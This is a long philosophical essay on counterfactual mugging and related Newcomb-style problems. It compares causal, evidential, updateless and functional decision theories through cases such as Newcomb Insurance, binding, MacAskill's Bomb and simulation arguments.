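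If you know that there will be exactly ten muggings, and you apply this test each time you have to pay, you will never pay, although always paying would leave you ahead in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Suppose you have paid nine times and the tenth coin lands tails. Paying again would leave you $1,000 worse off than having no policy, so you would refuse. Omega foresees this, and would give you nothing if the tenth coin landed heads after nine tails. If the first nine coins land tails, you therefore have nothing to gain by paying in the ninth round, and you would refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so you never win anything either. Gauthier doesn't discuss this example, but he accepts that a rational agent will be unable to form some intentions that would have benefited them.

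### Dominance across a series of choices

Arif Ahmed's argument against CDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* raises the question of whether to judge choices together. The simplest case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle is also a reason to accept a sequential version, on which you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative would make you better off.

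His example, Newcomb Insurance, has two stages. You first choose between an opaque box alone and the opaque box together with a transparent one that is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before you look inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are as follows:

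| Your two choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on right | +125 | −75 |
| One box, bet on wrong | +75 | +75 |
| Both boxes, bet on right | +25 | +25 |
| Both boxes, bet on wrong | +175 | −25 |

At the second stage, a follower of CDT trusts the predictor and bets that the prediction was right. Whether they took one box or both, they will be $50 worse off than if they had made the other choice and bet the other way, whatever the prediction was. They therefore violate the sequential principle, and Ahmed concludes that they have no good reason to rely on the original principle.

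Schwarz disagrees in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He argues that you should make the most of your situation, that you control only your present choice, and that your later choice is like another person's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Schwarz favors taking one box and then betting that the prediction was right, even though taking both and betting the other way would have paid $50 more. If you made both choices at the same time, he would treat them as one decision.

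Ahmed's sequential principle compares series of acts that you would perform one after another in the same branch, with the prediction held fixed. Dominance between policies is different, because a policy in Leong's game assigns an act to heads and an act to tails, you perform only one of them, and Omega's prediction varies with the policy. Leong's game therefore contains no series of choices for the sequential principle to rule out. Ahmed's single-choice principle does apply, and it requires you to refuse, because paying makes you $100 worse off if the prediction stays the same. Schwarz's reply is also a problem for the middle position. If you can't control what you will do at a later stage, you can hardly control what you would have done had the coin landed the other way.

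In *An argument against causal decision theory*, the philosopher Jack Spencer defends the Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger amount to one that forces a smaller amount. A decision guarantees an amount if you know that a particular option in it would yield that amount, and forces an amount if you know that every option would. Spencer's reason for the principle is that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs has a similar name but is a different principle, about choosing between acts whose payoffs you already know.

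Spencer illustrates the principle with two rooms. In the first room, you get $35 whatever you do. In the second, you can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already filled the boxes. If it predicted that you would take one box, it put the whole $100 in the other. If it predicted that you would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Under CDT, the expected values of the boxes must add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and a follower of CDT never takes the envelope. The box they take is almost always empty. If they know this about themselves, they go to the first room for $35, even though they could have taken $40 in the second.

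Spencer doesn't extend the principle to series of choices. In his variant of Newcomb Insurance, a follower of CDT may well make a pair of choices that guarantees a loss of $15, when another pair would have guaranteed a gain of $25. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between the agent's earlier and later selves, and sees nothing irrational in either choice. He thinks the choice of rooms is different, because the agent gives up $5 only to protect themselves from their disposition to pick an empty box.

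Spencer's Guaranteed Principle ranks whole decisions against each other, whereas dominance ranks the policies within one problem. The principle also applies only when you know in advance the single amount you will get. A policy can dominate another while yielding different amounts in different branches, as always paying does when Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. In Leong's original game, the principle implies that a rational agent would rather choose a policy before the toss, when always paying yields a known $9,900, than face a decision where $9,000 is the only possible outcome. It doesn't settle whether to pay once you have seen heads, because you don't know what Omega predicted and so don't know how much you would end up with if you paid or refused.

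## Should you pay if you never committed to paying?

In Nesov's problem, you have no earlier promise, contract or plan to pay. You hear of the game after the coin has landed, and nothing you do now will bring you the $10,000. *Counterfactual Mugging* ends with the question of whether someone who gives up the $100 anyway is winning.

### The case for refusing

Chris Leong leans towards paying, but he has also set out the case against it. He points out that someone who refuses can agree that refusing would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. They only deny that this matters now, so repeating the point doesn't answer their objection.

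It also doesn't help to say that you would have committed to paying had you known. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed to taking one box, you will find the million there because the predictor foresaw your choice. Acting as though you had committed to paying Omega only leaves you $100 poorer, and you are free to refuse.

The appeal to winning also seems to favor refusal. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues that rational agents should win, and should drop any rule of reasoning that gets in the way. He says you can just take one box, without believing that your choice fills it. Leong answers that you can likewise just keep the $100. Among the people Omega asks for money, those who refuse always leave with more. A payer can say that he meant winning on average, judged before the toss, but the two sides disagree about whether to judge from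 that point.

DiGiovanni (2024) gives a fuller defence in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay mostly about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from the fact that you exist and find yourself where you do. On his version of EDT, you choose the best available act given everything you know. If you can bind yourself before the toss, that is the best act. If you are "born into" the problem, as he puts it, you can only pay or refuse, and refusing is better. DiGiovanni says he can't show that people are wrong to hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be optimal by some prior. But he sees no reason to decide as if he were still in a position he has left, because the heads world, which had equal weight before the toss, now "simply doesn't exist" in his view.

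He applies the same reasoning where it costs more. In an example adapted from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell one waking from another. With round numbers, the bets could be these:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
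| Bet offered at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Both | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 on average. Suppose that when Beauty wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many wakings. She also knows that on tails she will choose the same way both times. The second bet is worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. Between the two bets, she loses $2 whichever way the coin landed.

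DiGiovanni says that Beauty should bind herself on Sunday to take only the first bet, if she can. If she can't, he thinks she is still right to take the second when she wakes. By the definition used earlier, declining every bet has a guaranteed gain over taking both. So his reason for refusing Omega also justifies some guaranteed losses, and anyone who wants to turn down gains only when they are merely expected needs a different reason.

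He cites the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality" as a precedent. This is roughly the view that what you should do now depends on your current state, and that your earlier self has no special authority over you.

### Changing yourself in advance

People often reply to the refuser that an agent who foresaw offers like Omega's would change itself into one that pays. It can't list every offer it might meet, so the sensible change is to adopt a general rule. From then on, it will act as it would have committed itself to act if it had known of the problem when it made the change. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the result "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent started with.

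A Son of EDT can pay Omega even if it has never heard of the game before, so the lack of a specific promise is not enough to justify refusing. The problem stays hard only if the agent never made a general commitment either.

Which offers the change covers depends on when the agent made it, just as with a specific commitment. A Son of CDT pays only if Omega made its prediction after the change, while a Son of EDT also pays if the prediction came first. Either kind of agent refuses if it changed itself only after hearing that the coin landed tails, because by the standards it held when it changed, it had no reason to include the offer it already faced. The argument from self-modification gives good grounds to expect that agents with foresight will end up paying, but it doesn't give someone who is asked before making any such change a reason to pay.

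A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay objected that if updateful agents would make themselves updateless when they got the chance, nearly all agents will eventually be updateless. The commenter thought it would be odd if the correct way to decide were one that hardly any agent used. DiGiovanni replied that, unlike those agents, he has no predecessor who bound him.

The commenter then suggested that you might resolve today that, if you ever conclude that being updateless is right, you will adopt it using the probabilities you hold now instead of those you hold by then. When you reach that conclusion, you may reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if anyone had told you about the idea. Since you only failed to make it by accident, the commenter suggested, you could act as if you had. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical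 predecessor, which isn't his own.

The commenter is right that the date of a commitment can be an accident, but it often still matters, since people don't usually owe money under contracts they would have signed but didn't. One of Nesov's first readers proposed a test in which a prize company comes to your house while you are out, with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one on your behalf. It is worth $5,000 on average when he buys it, but it loses. Do you owe Bob $100?

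One reader thought so. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to keep up, that you may want him to do the same again, and that whether he handed over a prize didn't depend on your willingness to cover a loss. Bob has also lost money, whereas Omega has spent nothing and you will never see it again. The intuition that you should repay Bob seems to rest mostly on features that Nesov removed.

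### Choosing how to choose

Demski, in an exchange with Leong, tried to extend the case for paying from future offers to present ones. He argued that thinking about decision-making in the abstract is partly thinking about how you want to decide in future, so it counts against a procedure if it would have you want to commit to one act and then perform another. You might reconsider when Omega turns up, but you would need principles for doing so, and if those principles lead you to refuse, you can already see that they are worse.

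He compares this to a trip to the grocery store. You may plan to go and then change your mind on learning that the store is closed. But you shouldn't both plan to go even if the store is closed and then turn back on learning that it is. A follower of CDT does something like this with Omega, since he plans to pay if the coin lands tails and then refuses when it does.

Demski also considers which standard to use in comparing procedures. If a follower of EDT asks which procedure will score best in each future situation, judged from within that situation, the answer is EDT, since EDT already uses that standard. Demski thinks this is circular, because one could justify any procedure in the same way. If she asks which procedure scores best by her present estimate, she arrives at UDT. He thinks she should use her present estimate, because she is choosing between procedures now. If someone objects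 that they can't change their own nature so radically, Demski replies that they could do it easily if they believed the other answer was right.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines a similar standard, which Skyrms raised in 1982. A decision rule is self-recommending if it ranks following the rule among the best complete strategies for all the decisions you might face. Failing this standard is harmless when agents expect to give in to temptation, forget what they know or change their values. An alcoholic may think it best to go to the bar and not drink, yet stay at home because she expects to drink if she goes. But even without such complications, neither CDT nor EDT is always self-recommending. For instance, before the toss in Nesov's problem, EDT ranks the strategy of paying above that of following EDT.

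Leong accepts all of this for future offers. He is interested in the mugging that is already happening, where he thinks paying is hardest to justify. He responded to the argument that anyone considering the puzzle is already thinking ahead by saying that you can just as well imagine a mugging that left you no time to think. In his view, saying that the purpose of decision theory is to guide your later acts comes close to proving the conclusion by definition. He also thinks that a conflict between what you would commit to and what you then do is only *some* evidence against a procedure. It might persuade someone to give up $100 but not to undergo torture.

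He gives the example of losing your hand now because this would have saved your life had the coin landed the other way. Judged by the prior, agreeing to this could be well worth it, so the argument for giving up your hand is as good as the argument for paying $100. People's reluctance suggests that some of them agree to pay Omega because $100 is a small loss. One reply in the discussion appeals to trust between people. Suppose someone is willing to risk great harm for you because they trust you to do the same, and you can now save them from a fatal injury by giving up your hand. Many would feel bound to do it. In that case, however, the person who trusted you exists and faces a real injury.

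Leong mentions a simpler reason to pay: your analysis might be wrong. He says a chance of about 1 in 50 is enough to justify paying. This matches Nesov's numbers if you count paying as a gain of $4,950 when the updateless view is right and a loss of $100 when it isn't, since the two balance at 100/5,050, or just under 2%. This is sensible to consider if Omega ever appears, but as Leong says, it doesn't help anyone understand which view is right. It also depends on the gain being much larger than the loss. If Omega asked for $9,000 instead of $100, paying would have an expected gain of only $500 before the toss, and you would need to be almost 95% sure of the updateless view to justify it.

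Demski mostly leaves open whether an agent should pay in any single mugging. An agent has to learn, so it may refuse a few times before it starts to pay, and the only clear requirement is that it not refuse forever. If it has had no chance to learn, he grants that refusing is reasonable, but adds that any other behavior is too. He thinks we can learn little from such cases, because evolution or a designer has already done some of every agent's thinking for it. He also warns that much of his argument fails for agents with limited reasoning ability.

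These concessions seem to settle Leong's question in the refuser's favor, at least on Demski's own terms. If an agent that truly comes to the problem fresh can reasonably do anything, rationality doesn't require it to pay.

### Binding and plans

Philosophers had already argued about agents who do badly only because they can't commit. Meacham takes one such case from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

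Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking this one makes her better off and can't by itself get her expelled. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself at the start, she would take a large finite number of pieces and get nearly 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't blame Eve's reasoning. As Meacham quotes them, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. A refuser can use the principle to explain why he isn't troubled by missing the expected $4,950, since he would have signed a contract to pay if someone had offered him one.

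By "binding" Meacham means having an extra option that takes you straight to the result of a plan. Willpower wouldn't help, because someone who carried out a plan that CDT forbids would no longer be following CDT. (Resolute choosers accept that consequence.)

The principle helps followers of EDT more than followers of CDT. Followers of CDT end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, and one defence is to find cases where followers of EDT do badly too. In Frank Arntzenius's 2008 example, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether your bet will win. A follower of EDT who hears "win" would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears "lose" she would rather lose $1 than $2, so she always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to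 lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

If a follower of EDT can bind herself before hearing the prediction, she bets on the Yankees too. Binding herself also makes her rich in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But if the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem filled the boxes before a follower of CDT was born, binding himself can't affect what is in them, so he still takes both and gets $1,000. Likewise, if Omega made its forecast before he was born, binding himself couldn't have changed it, so he can't blame his refusal to pay on the lack of a contract.

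Meacham argues for rejecting the Binding Principle. His alternative, cohesive decision theory, evaluates acts by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace this approach to him and to Gauthier. It applies even to someone who never had the chance to commit, so it can support paying Omega. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, group cohesive decision theory with FDT as a theory that agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

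Meacham says the argument from wealth counts against a rule only if people who follow the rule could expect in advance to do better by choosing differently. If an agent's initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes, it never expects to gain by taking one box. Likewise, an agent that came into existence certain of tails never expected to gain $4,950 by paying. Someone who hadn't heard of the game is different, because they would have given the coin even odds if asked.

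Theories that rely on actual plans give you less reason to pay Omega. Gauthier argues that you should drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle because you would be carrying out a commitment that has left you better off. In Nesov's problem you have made no commitment, and paying would fail Gauthier's 1994 test even if you had.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests another way to understand such verdicts, as a matter of "cooperating with your past self". On this view, the reason to pay lies outside decision theory, so someone who refuses has let their past self down rather than miscalculated. This fits a person who breaks a resolution better than it fits the person in Nesov's case, whose past self never asked for anything.

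### If you might be the simulation

Even a follower of CDT can have reason to pay if he might be Omega's simulation and cares about the original's money. If Omega runs the simulation only on heads, he needs, as before, a credence above 1/101 that he is the simulation. If Omega runs it whichever way the coin lands, half of the simulated payments earn the original nothing, so the threshold rises to 1/51.

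Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this idea can go. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT who gives equal credence to being the real chooser and the simulation values taking one box at

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, you can think of it as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate you or fill the box at random. One rule, generalised thirding, gives each position you might be in a credence proportional to how often you expect it to occur. You are then the simulation with probability 1/3, and taking one box is still better by about $332,667.

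Agents often depend on one another in more complicated ways than this. Cooper and colleagues let the probabilities with which other parts of the world act be functions of the probabilities with which you act. They prove that if these functions are differentiable (vary smoothly), one can always assign credences and effects to your possible positions so that every policy that is best from the outset is also acceptable under CDT. A policy is best from the outset here in EDT's sense, which counts your policy as evidence about everything that depends on it. The proof assumes that choices are random and independent of one another given the policies. It also uses a version of CDT on which a policy is acceptable if, when you expect to follow it, no single act looks better.

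A follower of CDT may also find bad policies acceptable. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with her memory erased in between and must cooperate both times for it to count. Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times at each decision and then copied the majority with probability 5/6. Three policies are acceptable to CDT:

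| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy she could have, and the second is the worst. The theorem therefore shows that CDT can permit the best policy, but not that CDT will lead anyone to adopt it.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the functions can be discontinuous, there is a problem where CDT does not even permit the only best policy, under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. First, you give some credence to being any exact copy of yourself that might exist, and treat your act as making the copy more likely to do the same. Second, you give no credence to being in positions that can't arise.

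Suppose that in Nesov's problem Omega simulates you only on heads. The simulation and the real request on tails then each occur with probability one half, so under generalised thirding you give each a credence of one half. A follower of CDT therefore values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same value an updateless agent calculates.

But to reach that conclusion, he has to think heads as likely as tails just after Omega has told him that the coin landed tails. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that this subtly breaks the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega would be telling the simulation something false. The argument gives him a reason to pay by making him less sure of his situation than Nesov intended.

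The argument that you might be Omega's simulation is also fragile. A rough simulation of a complicated agent may choose differently from the original. Or Omega might simulate someone who reasons exactly as you do but wants something else. If you want paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, it can show Omega what your reasoning leads to without wanting to help you. Omega also may not run simulations at all. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you could still identify with the prediction, because it matches whatever you do. But a forecast that someone works out from your past behavior doesn't seem to be something you might turn out to be.

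### Caring about the self who saw heads

You might pay because you care about the version of you who sees heads, even though your coin landed tails. A little concern is enough. If you value a dollar for that other self at more than one cent of your own, $10,000 for them is worth more to you than your $100. A follower of EDT who cares this much can pay without ignoring anything she has observed, because paying is conclusive evidence that the other self would have received the money. A follower of CDT still refuses, because nothing he does on tails causes a payment on heads.

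If the heads world really exists, caring about what happens there is ordinary concern for someone far away. Nesov ruled that out by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds, which leaves a preference about something that never happened. Leong doubts that counterfactuals are part of the world rather than part of how we think about it. Even if they are, he says, we can imagine an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves, just as we can imagine one that likes being hit on the head with a hammer. DiGiovanni says that he doesn't care about his counterfactual selves, and that the real world has enough problems already.

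This concern seems to be a value that a rational agent may have or lack. Before the toss, everyone gives weight to heads because it may be what happens to them. That weight reflects their uncertainty, so it doesn't imply that they will still care about heads once the uncertainty has gone. To show that they must, you would need to argue that they should keep their prior weights after the observation, which is the updateless principle itself.

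### Which reasons stand on their own

People often give these reasons together, as if each strengthened the others. *Disentangling four motivations* separates them by asking what could move someone who isn't already updateless:

| Reason for acting updatelessly | Covers an offer you met before making any change? | Works for a follower of CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| You would change yourself in advance | No | Yes, for predictions made after the change |
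| You care about counterfactual worlds | Yes, if you give enough credence to their existence | No |
| You might be a simulation | Yes | Yes |
| You reject the updateful theories | Yes | He gives up CDT |

The condition in the second row is strict. An agent doesn't need this credence if it cares about worlds it believes are unreal, but it may then be unclear what the agent is caring about.

Unlike the others, the last reason doesn't start from standards you already accept. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* attributes most of its force to the trouble updateful theories have with anthropic reasoning, such as Beauty's certain loss of $2. DiGiovanni replies that her loss shows a mistake only if you already think her choices on Sunday and on waking must fit together, or that she should choose by the prior. He adds that agents who don't update on their own existence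 can also face sure losses, if some of those who choose as they do have slightly different evidence.

Someone who has just heard "tails" may have made no general commitment, be sure that they aren't a simulation, and not care about a self who doesn't exist. Only the last reason could then persuade them to pay, and accepting it means giving up the view that they should decide based on what they now know.

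## Can it be rational to choose an act known to be worse?

If you pay Omega after tails, you knowingly choose an act that leaves you $100 worse off than refusing. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, holds that no plausible theory can recommend this. Under his principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, you should choose the act with the highest utility when you are certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring.

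Counterfactual mugging meets both conditions once the coin has landed tails. Omega is honest, so you know that the coin landed tails, that paying loses you $100, and that refusing loses you nothing. You don't know what Omega predicted, but the prediction doesn't affect your payoff on tails. By Guaranteed Payoffs, you should refuse. The argument uses no probabilities, so your prior doesn't matter.

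One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that you have credence 1 in your evidence, and that one could write a very similar principle for near-certainty. That principle would have to account for the stakes, since even a slight chance of heads can lead a follower of EDT to pay.

Some of MacAskill's readers complained that the principle assumes CDT. But followers of EDT obey it too, since they also evaluate acts given everything they have observed. The principle divides updateful theories, which accept it, from updateless theories, which reject it.

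### Bomb

MacAskill describes a case he calls Bomb to show how bad the violations can get. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

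CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right. FDT recommends Left because it compares what would happen under each possible output of your decision procedure. If your procedure output Left, the simulation would have output Left too, so the box would be empty and you would keep your $100.

The calculation behind this is short. Write *ε* for the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and *D* for the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Assume that she simulated you reading the note, and that you would take Left for free if it were empty. Someone whose policy is to take Left despite the note meets a bomb only if the predictor errs, so the policy costs *ε* × *D* on average. Someone whose policy is to take Right pays $100 unless she errs. Left is therefore the better policy when

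*ε* × *D* < (1 − *ε*) × $100,

which holds as long as *D* is below about 10²⁶ dollars. Seen from before the prediction, the $100 is an insurance premium against a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. People run far greater risks when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

One commenter under MacAskill's essay thought the case exploits our poor judgment about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He guessed that most people would refuse $100 to press a button that had the same minute chance of burning them to death. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. Someone who can see that the fine is in Left still has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. The conflict is the same, but taking Left now seems unlucky or stubborn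 rather than insane.

Doubts about the story can also make Right attractive. Suppose you give probability *f* to the bomb being there whatever you would have done, perhaps because the predictor was a fraud. Taking Left is then the better policy only if *D* is below about $100/*f*. That limit is $100 million if *f* is one in a million, and $1 million if *f* is one in ten thousand. No real person could get *f* anywhere near 10⁻²⁴. So you could be fully updateless and still take Right in any situation you might actually meet. The feeling that Right is obviously correct is therefore weaker evidence for Guaranteed Payoffs than it seems.

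### What did the predictor predict?

Readers who accept the story still disagree about what it describes, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. One commenter pointed out that the best policy depends on what it saw.

If the predictor simulated you seeing an empty Left box, she learned what you do when there is no bomb. You would take Left in that case, so a bomb can be in front of you only if she made a mistake. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, which costs 10⁻²² dollars on average. UDT therefore recommends Right, as MacAskill does, and recommends Left only if she simulated you seeing a bomb.

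The note makes the predictor's error rate harder to maintain. If she always leaves a note that accurately states her prediction, she will be wrong every time about someone who always does the opposite of what the note forecasts. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 defence of FDT, calculated that if she leaves a note with probability *n* and it is accurate with probability *t*, such a person makes her err at least *n* × *t* of the time. To keep her error rate at 10⁻²⁴ with everyone she might meet, she needs *n* × *t* to be no higher than that. She must therefore leave almost no notes or lie in nearly all of them, and if she nearly always lies, her note is no longer a reason to believe the bomb is there.

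The wording does have this flaw, but correcting it doesn't help FDT. The error rate might apply only to people who aren't contrary, and a follower of FDT who takes Left whatever the note forecasts is easy to predict. Another fix is to remove the note. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026), Elias Schmied uses transparent boxes and stipulates that Omega predicted only what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. A contrary person can't refute this prediction, because if Omega foresees that he would take Left on seeing a bomb, it leaves Left empty and the prediction is never tested. The revised case is coherent, and the best policy still has you take Left and burn if Omega errs.

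### Two kinds of guarantee

The "guaranteed" in Guaranteed Payoffs is different from the "guaranteed" in a guaranteed gain. MacAskill's principle compares acts once you know everything that matters to their payoffs. A guaranteed gain is an advantage of one policy over another in every branch, including branches you now know to be unreal. The two can point in opposite directions:

| When you choose | Act required by Guaranteed Payoffs | Policy with a guaranteed gain |
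|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | None |
| Hitchhiker in the city, driver never wrong | Keep the money | Paying, by $999,000 |
| Two full transparent boxes, predictor never wrong | Take both | Taking one, by $999,000 |
| Bomb, predictor never wrong | Take Right | Taking Left, by $100 |
| Bomb as MacAskill describes it | Take Right | None |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, after heads | None | Always paying rather than never paying, by $9,900 |

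In the last row, you know how the coin landed but not what Omega predicted about your response to tails. You aren't certain of the payoffs, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

In another version, Omega announces its prediction before you answer. You then know both payoffs, and refusing is $100 better whatever Omega predicted, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to refuse. If you follow the principle, you will also refuse on tails, so Omega will have predicted refusal and you will get nothing. Someone who pays regardless of the announcement gets $9,900 however the coin lands. Neither MacAskill nor Leong discusses this version, but Leong's payoffs imply that obeying Guaranteed Payoffs can make you miss a guaranteed gain.

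Someone who accepts only guaranteed gains refuses to pay Omega, which agrees with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. But the principle isn't their reason for refusing, since they would violate it by paying a driver who never misjudges anyone. Several of MacAskill's readers thought the hitchhiker case was reason enough to reject Guaranteed Payoffs. One wrote that someone known to follow it couldn't make a credible promise.

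### Judging a choice by its odds

Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Yudkowsky and Soares, replied to MacAskill with an example of a small bet. A good predictor offers to toss a fair coin with you, staking $2 against your $1. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, the predictor pays only if it foresaw that you would have paid after losing. By Guaranteed Payoffs, you should back out after losing, because paying costs you a dollar and gets you nothing. But if you would back out, the predictor never pays you when you win. Someone who pays their losses gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents per toss on average. Vaniver objects that the principle prevents you from cooperating with yourself across the coin's two possible outcomes.

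The bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with smaller sums. Paying seems more natural here, but partly because you accepted the bet's terms by calling the coin before it landed, whereas in Nesov's problem you never agreed to a bet. A reader who thinks that gamblers should honor their debts can therefore pay Vaniver's predictor and refuse Omega.

Vaniver also compared MacAskill's objection to calling people who died in a plane crash morons for boarding. We should judge their decision by what they knew when they made it, and flying was safe enough. Likewise, he argued, Bomb focuses on the one case in a trillion trillion where taking Left goes wrong and ignores all the others, where it saves $100. Demski made the same point with the example of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that it was a bad bet.

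Unlike the passengers and the gambler, who chose before they knew the outcome, the person in front of the boxes has already seen the bomb. A closer comparison would be a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash and boards anyway, because boarding planes is a good policy. In ordinary life that would be absurd and also a bad policy, since a passenger can refuse doomed planes without making the others any less safe. You can't make such an exception in Bomb, because if you would take Right on seeing the bomb, the predictor will almost certainly put one there.

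Demski's other reply is that the two sides disagree partly about what "maximises utility" means, so a follower of FDT can say that it is CDT and EDT that fail to maximise utility in Bomb. They fail when judged by the prior, as UDT judges success. Demski adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite account of how agents get into it, and that this account supplies the prior. If you came across the same two boxes and no predictor had ever been involved, a follower of FDT would also take Right. Followers of CDT and EDT treat the two situations as the same problem, while a follower of FDT treats them as completely different.

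MacAskill finds this use of the prior unappealing. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus. He says that avocado does best by your prior, but that you should obviously eat the hummus. Demski replied that the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. He is right, and an updateless agent checks the weather forecast before deciding about an umbrella for the same reason. MacAskill's example is an objection to using the prior to judge individual acts, but UDT uses it to judge policies.

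Schwarz and Demski disagree about whether the way you came to face a choice can matter once you know everything about the choice itself. Schwarz says it generally doesn't, while Demski thinks it always can.

### Could you be the simulation?

Another defence is that you don't know the act is worse. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that MacAskill is wrong to say that a follower of FDT takes Left in the full knowledge that he will burn. Because the predictor's simulation of you had the same evidence as you have, you can't tell whether you are the real person, who would burn, or the simulation, whose choice of Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty.

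The essay illustrates this with Identical Rooms, which works like AlephNeil's game: you accept or decline Omega's gamble without knowing how the coin landed. Asking whether you should accept *if the coin landed tails* makes no practical sense, because you can't know that it did. The essay claims that counterfactual mugging is the same problem if Omega predicts by simulation, because on heads a simulated Omega tells a simulated you that the coin landed tails.

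In Bomb, the argument works less well for a follower of CDT than it does in counterfactual mugging, because whichever box he expects to take, he has good reason to take it. Suppose he cares about the real person as himself, and his credence that he is in a given position is proportional to how often that position arises. The simulation always sees a bomb. If he expects to take Left, the real person almost never sees one, so he is almost certainly the simulation and can take Left safely. If he expects to take Right, the real person almost always sees a bomb too, so he has an even chance of being real, and taking Left would risk burning to death to save $100.

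The defence also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter on the essay imagined a predictor that carefully analyses your brain instead of simulating you. FDT still seems to recommend Left in that case, but you no longer have any particular reason to think you might be a simulation. Others replied that FDT never needed that possibility. If so, the possibility can't justify the recommendation in general, and a follower of FDT must be willing to take Left while certain of being real.

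*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives two answers to the simulation argument. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows they aren't the simulation. This stipulation is fair, but an accurate, unconscious simulation would follow the same steps and wrongly conclude that it isn't the simulation. Second, decision theory generally assumes self-interest, so if I am the simulation, I have no reason to care whether someone outside it keeps $100.

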